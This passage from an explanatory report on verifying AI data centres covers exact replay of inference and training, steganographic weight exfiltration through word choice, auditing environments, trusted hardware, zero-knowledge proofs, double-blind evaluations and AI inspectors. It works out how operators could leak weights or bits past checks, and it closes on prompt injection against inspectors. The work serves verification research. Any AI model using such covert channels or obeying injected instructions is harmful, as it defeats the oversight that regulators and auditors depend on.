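| Usual software, with batch sizes logged | None expected, but not measured | Cankaya |
| Kernels that ignore batch size | About 20% of throughput | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Kernels that ignore batch size, in DeepSeek-V4 | "Minimal" | DeepSeek |
| The same order of additions on every type of GPU | Under 30% for large matrix multiplications, about 60% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights | Arun and colleagues |

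A 20% loss would be equivalent to losing 40,000 GPUs at the example facility, or about $5 billion a year in sales when fully occupied. Those lost sales are more than half of what the data centre cost to build, and a 20% loss is twice the ceiling that Cankaya set for monitoring. If every calculation took 60% longer, the loss would be 75,000 GPUs. DeepSeek's experience suggests that careful engineering can avoid most of this loss, but the company was describing its own product. Someone still needs to measure how much work a busy commercial server does with and without these kernels.

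Using whole numbers would avoid the rounding problem, because their sum is the same in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a system of this kind produced identical results on CPUs and GPUs, but it compares the system's speed only with a slow version of the same program. It therefore does not show how fast the system is relative to normal inference.

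### Messages hidden in the choice of words

Any tolerance in the comparison gives the operator some freedom. If a replay would accept either "big" or "large" at some point in a reply, the operator can choose between them to send a secret bit to an accomplice posing as a customer. Hiding a message in ordinary content like this is called *steganography*.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much hidden data a server could send in a reply without being flagged. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at a position, the server's choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, and the limit for the reply is the sum over all positions. The paper's likelihood score sometimes rated honest tokens as extremely suspicious, so the researchers added a second test, which checks whether the token is among the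 model's eight highest-scoring ones. A suspicious token that passes this test can carry at most 3 bits.

The paper tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a server could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what it could send unchecked, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. Even if only 0.01% of honest tokens were flagged, about 6% of honest 600-token replies would contain a flagged token, so a single flag can't prove theft.

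Picking one token from Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 takes roughly 17 bits. If the 0.5% is a share of those 17 bits, it comes to a little under 0.1 bit per token. At 0.1 bit, the example facility could leak

400,000,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

A 1-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so it could leave the building in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. With no check, it could leave in 20 minutes, although the replies would be gibberish. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days for a model of the same size, but they assumed 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, and the example facility sends out about 140 times as much text.

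The same leak could carry about two billion 100-token messages a day, far more than a covert influence campaign would need. Cankaya hoped a strict gateway would limit leaks to 100 bits a second, and this one is 400,000 times that rate. A tolerance that looks negligible for one reply would therefore remove most of the gateway's protection.

The 2.3 days are a worst case, in which the operator uses all the freedom it has on every server. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller. In their experiments, only about 2% of positions gave the server a real choice, usually between two tokens. At about 0.02 bit per token, leaking the same model would take 12 days, provided that the operator had no time to search for replies with more such positions.

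To stop the leak, the verifier would have to pool the scores from many replies and look for servers that choose the less likely token too often. Checking more replies one at a time would not work, because each reply is within the tolerance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the related problem of testing for theft continuously, which would otherwise raise more and more false alarms.

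Exact replay closes this channel, because only one reply is acceptable once the inputs, seed and log are fixed. The operator could still influence the reply through what it logs, for example by running each pass at two batch sizes and keeping the result that suits its message. With the facility's GPUs in groups of eight, it could send at most about 0.4 million bits a second this way, a hundredth of the earlier figure, and would halve the facility's output. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size would prevent this, but they would also erase the traces of secret requests added to a batch. Cankaya notes that an agreement could require whichever kind of kernel reveals the property being verified.

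The parties should fix the seeds by a coin flip, since an operator that chose them freely could try several until the model wrote something useful to it. An exact match also doesn't show that a request was harmless. If a prompt contained secret results and asked the model to repeat them in disguised form, the replay would pass, because the approved model did write the answer.

### Replaying a training run

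Training is harder to sample because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To replay a step in the middle of a run, the verifier needs the complete state at that point, which consists of the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them. The averages typically take up twice as much space as the weights. For a model with a trillion weights and 32 bits per number, one saved state, or *checkpoint*, would be 12 terabytes.

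If the operator saved 10,000 checkpoints during a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would take up 120 petabytes, which is manageable compared with the example facility's text archive. But replaying the stretch of work between two consecutive checkpoints would take about 6,900 GPU-hours, whereas an average customer request takes about three GPU-seconds. Replaying a sample of 100 stretches would take 1% as much computation as the original run, and would detect cheating with 95% probability only if at least about 3% of the stretches were false.

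The operator might need to falsify only one stretch. It could record honest training, replace the weights with those of a secret model, and then record honest training again. A random sample of 100 stretches would have a 1% chance of including the switch. One earlier protocol, Proof-of-Learning, therefore replays the stretches in which the weights changed most. Another, Proof-of-Training-Data, tests each checkpoint for signs that it has memorised the data the operator says was just used. Arun and colleagues consider such methods suitable only for low-value tasks, because researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on them.

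Their own protocol, Verde, can find a single false step because two parties carry out the whole run. If the final weights differ, a *referee* with little computing power settles the dispute:

1. Each party sends hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the last one on which they agree.
2. Both parties rerun the stretch after it and save checkpoints more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
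3. Each party sends hashes of every operation within that step.
4. The referee recomputes the first operation on which they differ and rejects the party that got it wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the parties have to repeat less than 6% of the run to settle a dispute. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1%, but storing the weights for an 8-billion-weight model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. Hashing one checkpoint of that model took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

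The protocol works only if at least one of the two parties is honest. A company that rents computing power from strangers can reasonably hire two of them. In an AI agreement, the second party would have to be a cluster that the verifier trusts, and checking a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take another 69 million GPU-hours. The method is therefore more practical for small models, or for short stretches of a run that other evidence has made suspicious. A cryptographic proof would not need a second run, but according to Arun and colleagues, producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the original computation. For a model with just 125 million weights, one training step took about 15 minutes to prove.

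Exact reproduction matters more in training than in inference, because small differences carry over from each step to the next, but it is also harder to achieve. The calculations that update the weights use atomic additions more often than inference does, and Cankaya did not test them. He says that frontier developers already prefer alternatives to atomic additions because they make training more reproducible and stable. Arun and colleagues needed identical results on different GPUs, and their library made training the 1-billion-weight Llama model about 60% slower. The same overhead on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would add about 41 million GPU-hours, not counting the checking itself.

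## Examining secret records without exposing them

To replay a record, a machine needs the model's weights, a customer's prompt and the recorded reply, all in readable form. An operator who owns that machine can make it report a match whatever the result, but if the verifier owns it, the verifier could read the data the operator wants to protect.

The parties can check secret records without exposing them in three ways. They can run the check on several computers in a sealed room and release only the output that all of them produce, they can trust a commercial chip to run the check, or the operator can prove the result mathematically.

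### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya favours the sealed room, which he calls an auditing environment. It contains at least three small clusters, all inside the operator's data centre and cut off from outside networks. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so that a single flaw or act of sabotage is unlikely to affect them all. An audit runs as follows:

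1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants checked, over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching records and the log needed to repeat the work. Optical splitters give every cluster the same input.
3. Each cluster hashes the records and compares the results with the hashes captured earlier.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation and applies the agreed tests.
5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they all agree, the verdict leaves on a link that both sides can watch.

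If the records pass, the verdict can just repeat the challenged hashes. If they don't, it can list the hashes of the suspicious records without releasing any text.

The link in the first step must be one-way so that it can bring challenges in but not carry weights out. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The operator can also add splitters to check that nothing travels backwards. Verdicts leave through a device that retransmits them with new timing, as hashes do at the gateway.

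The verifier's cluster can't send out part of the weights in place of a verdict, because the other clusters would not produce the same message. For the same reason, the operator's cluster can't issue a false pass. However, either cluster can block a verdict by disagreeing, and an operator that expects to fail might do so. Cankaya would treat any disagreement as grounds for an investigation. A third cluster helps because, with only two, investigators would not know which one to suspect.

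Agreement among the clusters doesn't protect against a test designed to leak secrets. If a program reports a failure whenever a certain bit of the weights is 1, three honest clusters will all report the same result and reveal the bit. Both sides must therefore approve and sign each program, and the clusters must check for both signatures before running it. Honest clusters may also give different results for a borderline record if their chips round differently, which is another reason to prefer exact replay.

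The computers are cheap compared with the data centre. Each cluster would need at least 25 GPUs, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to hold a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. Three clusters would need at least 75, or about 0.04% of the example facility's GPUs. They would cost about $3.5 million at the data centre's average cost per GPU. Guards and separate supply chains could easily cost more. Cankaya thinks the whole environment might fit into three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than the rest of the building.

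He leaves several practical questions open, including how to install and power the clusters securely. It is also unclear how many environments an operator should have. If every site has its own, no record has to leave the building, but secrets could leak from more places. A shared environment would be easier to guard, but the operator would have to send its records there.

### Fast machines that don't know the answer

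A state can be most confident in a computer simple enough to check completely. AI chips are far too complex for that, but a simple computer would take too long to rerun a large model. Cankaya divides each cluster into an *instructor*, a small device that its owner trusts, and an *executor*, made of ordinary AI chips that nobody has to trust.

The instructor gives the executor the inputs but withholds the result that the operator recorded. The executor runs the computation and returns its own result, which the instructor compares with the recorded one. If a sabotaged executor knew the recorded result, it could copy it without doing the work. Because it is *blinded*, the obvious way for it to find the answer is to run the computation correctly.

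This is more complicated for text because each token in a reply is both a result and an input to the next step. The instructor would have to ask for each token before revealing the recorded one. Asking token by token is slower than processing the finished reply in one pass, but an exact replay has to repeat the original steps anyway.

Blinding fails if the executor can work out the false answer by itself, for instance because it contains a hidden copy of the forbidden model. But the operator would have to sabotage the executors in all three clusters in the same way to get a false pass.

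Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, in which a small hardware "sentry" holds back a processor's output until it has repeated the arithmetic. The prototype sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware design code, so engineers might be able to prove it correct. But TrustGuard relies on one sentry that everyone trusts, and it was designed for an ordinary processor. It therefore supports the principle but doesn't show that the approach would work for a cluster running a large model.

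### What a deliberate fault can reveal

Suppose the verifier's cluster contains hidden code that reads the operator's secrets. The code can leak each secret bit by reporting the correct verdict if the bit is 0 and a wrong one if it is 1. A wrong verdict makes the clusters disagree, so no verdict is released. The verifier can therefore learn the bit from whether a verdict is released.

At one bit per verdict, daily verdicts could leak 365 bits a year. An encryption key is often 256 bits long, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights would need only the key to read them. Cankaya accepts some hidden communication capacity at the operator's servers because a very slow channel can support little useful AI work. He is much stricter about the auditing environment, where he says even a few bits can matter.

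He therefore wants the parties to agree on a budget for faults and investigate if a device exceeds it. If at most *k* of *N* verdicts may fail, the faults can form

C(*N*, 0) + C(*N*, 1) + … + C(*N*, *k*)

different patterns, where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* verdicts out of *N*. The leak is at most the base-2 logarithm of that sum. With one verdict a day and three permitted faults a year, there are about 8.1 million patterns, which can carry 23 bits. If the environment issued a separate verdict on each of 3,000 records a day, the same three faults could carry 58 bits. A single verdict on each day's sample is therefore safer. It should also leave at a fixed time, because a delay could carry information too.

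The budget has to allow for genuine breakdowns. If honest clusters disagree ten times a year, a limit of three would lead to repeated investigations, while a limit of ten would let a dishonest verifier send about 63 bits. The parties can't choose a sensible limit until they have run the equipment for some time, and Cankaya doesn't suggest one.

### What three decades of nuclear work found

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a warhead, but the measurements would also reveal details of its design. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurements and shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

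Cankaya describes two American systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on a simple computer that both sides can inspect completely. TRIS uses custom hardware for one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. CIVET is easier to adapt, but TRIS gives a saboteur less to exploit. An auditing environment needs CIVET's flexibility because models and rules change, but it must do far more computation than either system. In Cankaya's design, the instructor can stay almost as simple as TRIS because the executor does the heavy computation.

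According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics for nuclear inspections that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple custom chips. One review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Tests can show that a device gives the right answers, but they can't rule out a hidden function triggered by a particular signal.

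This record is a strong argument against basing an agreement between rival states on one shared processor. It is weaker evidence on whether three mutually suspicious clusters would be secure. An information barrier handles one measurement at a time, whereas an auditing environment would process new secrets every day for years, next to equipment the verifier supplied.

### One commercial chip instead

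A trusted execution environment could check the secret records on one machine. The operator would run an approved replay program in the protected area of a server, and the chip would sign the verdict along with its measurement of the program. Checking 3,000 records from the example facility would take about two and a half GPU-hours, plus time for encryption. A large model is less of an obstacle here than in a commercial service, because no customer is waiting and the program can load a few layers at a time.

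The chip's protection only partly suits an audit, because it hides data from the machine's owner, who already has the records. The operator worries that the program will pass the records to the verifier, and as Gloria Z points out, the hardware doesn't stop a program from sending data out. The operator therefore has to examine the program and control the outgoing link. The encryption is more useful to the verifier, which can use it to keep its tests secret until they have run.

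The signature could also leak information. The operator can recompute every hash at the gateway, but it can't recompute the signature because the signing key never leaves the chip. Common signature methods use a new random number each time, and a dishonest chip maker could choose that number to leak a few secret bits through the signature.

A regulator and a company that trust the same chip maker may accept this risk, and the risk of a stolen key, to get a system that has low overhead and is available now. Rival states face their original problem again, because the system depends on a shared processor and they could not agree on one.

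### Proving the result instead

With a zero-knowledge proof, the two sides don't have to share any hardware. The operator does the calculation on its own machines and produces a file that would be practically impossible to make if the result were false. The verifier checks the file on its own computer, with software it can write itself.

As Cankaya puts it formally, the operator proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

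*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is a public calculation and *x* and *y* are its public input and output. In an audit, *x* could be the hashes of the approved weights and the recorded traffic, *w* the weights and the text, and *y* the verdict "pass". The verifier learns that the operator has a suitable *w* but learns nothing else about it.

Many of these systems rely on a method called *sumcheck*, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the operator has committed to about a trillion numbers, each labelled with 40 binary digits, and claims to know their total.

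1. The operator sends a short polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the subtotals for labels that begin with 0 and with 1.
2. The verifier checks that the subtotals add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random value, usually neither 0 nor 1, and puts it into the polynomial. The result becomes the new claim.
3. They do the same for each of the other 39 digits.
4. The last claim concerns a single value, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

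An operator that starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial, which can agree with the true one at only a few values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a false total passes verification at no more than *nd*/|F|, where *n* is the number of rounds, *d* the degree of the polynomials and |F| the number of values the verifier can choose from. For 40 rounds, degree 3 and the 2¹²⁴ values that Sable uses, that is less than 1 in 10³⁵. In practice, the random values come from hashing the operator's earlier messages, so the operator can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

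A model's calculations consist mostly of sums of products, which suit this method. For other steps, such as exponentials, the proof shows that each input appears with its output in an agreed table.

### What stays hidden

A proof that reveals a few intermediate values is not zero-knowledge, even if each value looks harmless. A zero-knowledge system adds random numbers to mask whatever the proof reveals. Sable's proofs do reveal intermediate values, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. At 3,000 proofs a day, the verifier would have enough within a week. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

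*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that similarly gives up secrecy for speed. The method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values of an inference by Llama-2-7B. But each proof reveals some of those values and some of the weights, so a verifier could collect the model piece by piece. The method also relies on an assumption about how much internal values differ between models, as well as on cryptography.

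Even systems that hide a model's weights usually reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers, because the architecture determines the equations in the proof. Cankaya cites a method by Guo and colleagues that hides everything about the architecture except its approximate scale, but the method is for convolutional networks, which developers use mainly for images. A developer that considers its architecture a trade secret might therefore prefer an auditing environment.

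### Redoing the sum for 3,000 records

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving a sample of 3,000 records would take about 28 GPU-days. Later tests of zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model produced very different times from one another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports 388 seconds, while *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, excluding one-off preparation. These times depend heavily on the equipment and on what the researchers count.

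Newer systems are much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The FlashProve figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
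|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | 13 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token |
| GPU | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Tokens per proof | 2,048 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Time per proof | 803 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Tokens proved a second | 2.6 | 44 | 110 |
| Time for 3,000 proofs | 28 GPU-days | 3.2 GPU-days | 7.8 GPU-hours |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

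FlashProve's time per proof is an average, since it processes 24 requests together. Its 3,000 proofs would take up 56 gigabytes. An ordinary processor with 24 threads could check them all in about 44 minutes, with each proof taking 21 seconds on a single thread. Before making any proofs, the operator spends 39 minutes committing to the weights. That commitment covers about 16 million requests, or roughly 15 years at 3,000 a day.

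Anthropic's own comparison shows rapid progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the company says an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but hasn't published its code.

The example facility's model uses 100 billion weights per token, about six times as many as FlashProve's test model, and an average request has about 6,000 tokens. If proving time rises in proportion to both model size and request length, 3,000 proofs would take 11 GPU-days. Eleven H100s, less than 0.01% of the facility, could therefore keep up with a daily sample of that size. Cankaya assumes proving time grows only with the square root of model size, as zkLLM's results suggested, in which case five H100s would be enough.

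Proving everything is still infeasible. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. The operator would need at least 3.6 million H100s to cover just the 400 million tokens that the example facility generates each second.

### Where the new proofs fall short

For a sampled audit, the difference in arithmetic is now a bigger obstacle than speed. These systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while commercial servers use floating-point arithmetic. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reported a test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

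Solberg found the same kind of mismatch. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on 86.3% of tokens. If disagreements were independent, only about 5% of 20-token replies would match throughout. To use exact proofs, the operator would have to serve customers the whole-number version. The quality may be acceptable, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two common tests. But the operator would have to change the software on all its servers, not just the few used for audits.

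FlashProve's more flexible test checks every token of a reply but accepts some that are not the model's first choice. This leaves room for hidden messages, as an approximate replay does. Cankaya would prefer a proof that reproduces the original rounding exactly, but calls this an open problem.

The current version of FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, about a sixth of the average request. In its main benchmark, each proof covers a single generated token, although Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. FlashProve doesn't cover replies produced with random sampling. Sable covers them and has proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, but without hiding the weights.

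FlashProve also leaves a gap in customer privacy. It hides the weights from a customer who already has the prompt and the reply, but an outside auditor shouldn't see the prompt or the reply. The proof would therefore have to keep both hidden and show that they match a hash from the gateway. The added computation looks small. Solberg built a component that proves steps of the BLAKE3 hash function in 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, or about a millisecond for the 24 kilobytes of text in an average request. A complete system would still have to connect that component to a zero-knowledge proof of the inference and use the same hash function as the gateway.

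The verifier also relies on software being correct. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to confirm the protocol's main security properties. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, and a faster one that gave the same result on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code all match. Infobae reports that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk that this version doesn't address.

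Finally, a proof ties a reply to a commitment but doesn't show what kind of model the operator committed to. The operator could commit to a poor or dangerous model and still produce valid proofs. An evaluator has to test the model that matches the commitment before a proof can show that customers are getting an approved model.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the three methods for a daily sample of 3,000 records at the example facility. The figure for proofs assumes that a future system can handle requests of average length.

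| | Auditing environment | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side has to trust | Its own cluster, the optical parts and the guards | The chip maker and the approved program | The mathematics and its own software |
| Computing per day | About 7.5 GPU-hours | About 2.5 GPU-hours | About 270 GPU-hours |
| Possible leakage | About 23 bits a year, with one verdict a day and three permitted faults | Whatever a bad program or a dishonest chip sends out | The architecture, and perhaps clues from timing |

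A domestic regulator that wants to know which model a company is running could start with a trusted execution environment and move to proofs as they improve. Rival states would probably need to start with an auditing environment instead, although nobody has yet shown that one is secure against a state. Cankaya also chooses an auditing environment, with proofs as a fallback if they mature.

The choice between methods need not be permanent, because each can start from the same commitments. If the operator keeps its records, the verifier could ask years later for a proof of something that had already passed the clusters' checks. If researchers find a way to prove the floating-point arithmetic in those old records, an operator that corrupted the clusters today could be caught later.

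## Checking how models behave and what they are used for

A replay can show that an approved model wrote a reply, but not that the model deserved approval or that the reply was harmless. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI service is safe has to check three separate claims:

- **Same model:** customers are using the model that the evaluators tested.
- **Honest test:** the evaluation ran as the operator described it.
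- **Permitted use:** people used the model only for purposes that the rules allow.

The verifier can settle the first claim by comparing hashes. For the second, it can confirm which program ran on which data, but someone has to judge whether the test was good. Checking the third depends almost entirely on judgement, because a charity and a covert influence campaign might both ask for the same persuasive letter.

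### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

The evaluator records the hash of the weights it tested, and the verifier compares it with the hash the operator committed to for its service. If the hashes differ, so do the weights, but the difference may not matter. For example, compressing the weights after the test changes the hash even if the model behaves almost as before. The operator should therefore submit the version it plans to serve, and the parties should agree in advance which updates require a new test.

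Operators add standing instructions, content filters and tools to a model, and removing a filter can make the service more dangerous without changing the weights. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers agents, which are models that can act through tools. To show that the deployed agent is the documented one, the operator must keep run records that identify the model, the version of each tool description and the version of each control, such as a step that requires human approval, and all of these must match the versions in force. A draft US standard, NIST AI 300-1, covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. An operator can cover the whole system by committing to the filters, instructions and tool descriptions along with the weights.

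Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues combined the first two claims in *Attestable Audits*. Their prototype runs safety benchmarks in a trusted execution environment, and users can later check that they are talking to a model that passed.

### Testing secret weights with secret questions

Evaluators usually send their questions through the operator's ordinary service, so the operator could read them and train the next model on them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers almost never hand over their weights.

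In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test that kept both secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. The procedure had four main steps:

1. Each side submits the code it wants to run.
2. Both sides approve all the code and agree who will receive the results.
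3. The protected environment attests that it is running the approved code, and each side sends in its encrypted data.
4. The model answers the questions, and the results go only to the agreed recipient.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Gemini model, and the nonprofit OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the test. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, with unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

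The code is hard to approve because each side's program may contain trade secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the solution in the project's technical report. The owner splits its code into small units and hides the sensitive ones. Hidden units may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can then accept code it cannot read, because that code cannot send the prompts out.

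The pilot did not fully achieve this. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code was neither on the approved list nor inspected. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the evidence that Google had kept its word.

The test ran on a single H100. The technical report cites Nvidia's measurements for a computing overhead below 5% and attributes most of the expense to legal agreements and code review. In the example facility, 10,000 test questions of average length would take about eight GPU-hours, so a 5% slowdown would add about 25 minutes. Frontier models need many GPUs working together, so the partners' next goal is an encrypted cluster of several machines.

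AVERI received the model's replies and graded them itself, so it learned more than the score, but no more than a customer would learn by asking the same questions. If the parties want to reveal less, they can also run the grading program inside the protected environment and release only the score. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most 10 bits.

The pilot demonstrated the method, but the partners published no score, so the public learned nothing from it about Gemini's safety. Demand for the method is likely to grow because, according to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits starting in 2028.

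A perfectly attested test may still be a poor test. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record that links the model, marking scheme, input and result. Bicakci stresses that this record shows that the right model processed the right input, but not that the model's judgement was correct or fair.

### Summaries of private conversations

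To check how people use a model, someone or something has to read their conversations. Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could study how people use its assistant, Claude, without reading conversations one by one. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI models analyse the conversations instead. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the system anonymises and aggregates the information, keeping general patterns and leaving out private details. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what the public is searching for.

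Summaries can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to ask about. For example, the messages in an influence campaign may look harmless one at a time but suspicious as a group. However, a summary limited to general trends could easily miss a small group. A campaign of one million messages a day would account for about 17 in every million replies from the example facility.

Anthropic also runs Clio itself, on records it holds. For an outside verifier, the summaries would be evidence only if a trusted machine produced them from committed records. sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes a step in this direction by Google. Google's system runs a model with 4 billion weights in an attested environment and applies *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise that the result hardly depends on any one person. This protects customers well, but the noise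 also hides a violation by a single customer.

### An inspector with four possible answers

To check a specific suspicion, a verifier could use the AI auditor designed in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), which can read every file in a private collection but can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

The auditor is a language model controlled by software in a trusted execution environment, and it can list, search and read the operator's files. The operator first gives the auditor a hash of every file, so the operator can't swap a file during the audit. The verifier's AI system then breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them to the auditor one at a time. A simple filter blocks any reply other than one of four permitted words. The auditor also writes a full explanation, but encrypts it so that only the operator can read it.

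Rowstron tested the design on the code published with 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Each audit covered five broad questions, took 20 to 85 minutes, and needed 38 narrow questions on average. When asked whether the code implemented the paper, the system answered yes for 18 papers, partly for two and no for one. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly answered no all 21 times.

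It was less reliable on questions that required more judgement. Three of the five questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have changed those answers, but it changed 18 of the 63 (29%), including 8 of the 21 on cryptography. Rowstron's figure of below 20% is correct only if the total includes the two questions about the paper.

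Rowstron also put the same questions to a coding tool with full access to the files. It disagreed with the auditor on 11 of the 63 answers. In one case, the auditor called a codebase complete when, according to the tool, its source files were empty skeletons. The disagreements do not give a true error rate, because the tool and the auditor both used Google's Gemini models and may share mistakes, and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

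The experiment also didn't test whether the design keeps the files private. Rowstron's computer only imitated a trusted execution environment, and the auditor sent text from the files to a Gemini model run by Google. Running a smaller model inside the protected environment would keep the files private, but Rowstron expects it to reason less well.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using AI inspectors much more widely, to screen all the code at organisations likely to do restricted research and report only what bears on compliance. It notes that outsiders would have to confirm that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. The inspector can judge only what it receives, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that testing whether a log is complete requires a second record that the agent doesn't write. The hashes from the gateway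 could be that record for a data centre's traffic.

### What the answers give away

One of four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so *K* questions reveal at most 2*K* bits. Rowstron suggests a limit of 40 questions per session, or 80 bits. If the verifier asked 3,000 questions, the answers could reveal

3,000 × 2 = 6,000 bits

At 6,000 bits a day, copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take more than seven million years. But 6,000 bits can hold 750 characters of plain text, enough for a short paragraph describing a new training method, or 23 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Rowstron argues that 80 bits is too little to steal a key. This is true of a single session, but four sessions could leak 320 bits, enough for a 256-bit key.

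A verifier can learn a lot from far fewer questions if each one halves the possibilities. Ten yes-or-no questions can pick out one of 1,000 possible values for a training setting, and 20 can identify one customer among a million. The limit in bits also doesn't cover what response times reveal, since a slow answer may mean the auditor had a lot to read. Rowstron suggests making every answer take 20 minutes, but at that speed 3,000 questions would take six weeks.

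A strict limit on the number of questions makes violations harder to find. The table assumes that each question covers one randomly chosen record, 0.1% of records break the rules, and the inspector makes no mistakes.

| Questions | Most that the answers can reveal | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 bits | 4% |
| 300 | 600 bits | 26% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 bits | 95% |

Even the code audits would have run into the limit, since 7 of the 21 needed more than 40 questions.

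The verifier can reduce the leakage by asking one question about many records, such as whether more than 50 of 3,000 break the rules. The yes-or-no answer reveals 1 bit, however many records the inspector reads. The inspector's mistakes then become the main problem. As in an approximate replay, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 wrong flags, give or take about five. Violations in 1% of the records would roughly double the number of flags and usually trigger the alarm, but violations in 0.1% would add only three flags and go unnoticed. Making the inspector more accurate would therefore help catch rare violations more than allowing the verifier more questions would.

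The parties also need to control what the verifier may ask. Rowstron suggests letting the operator approve each question, but then the operator learns what the verifier suspects. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* instead describes a program inside the protected environment that can check questions against an agreed policy. The prototype works but has no published error rates. The flagged party can appeal by supplying more evidence, and a public log records failed appeals so that nobody can keep appealing until the inspector accepts one.

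### Text that manipulates the inspector

An AI inspector reads text written by people who may want it to reach the wrong verdict. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the material they are supposed to examine, a weakness called *prompt injection*. An operator could plant such instructions in its own code, and an accomplice posing as a customer could put them in a conversation.

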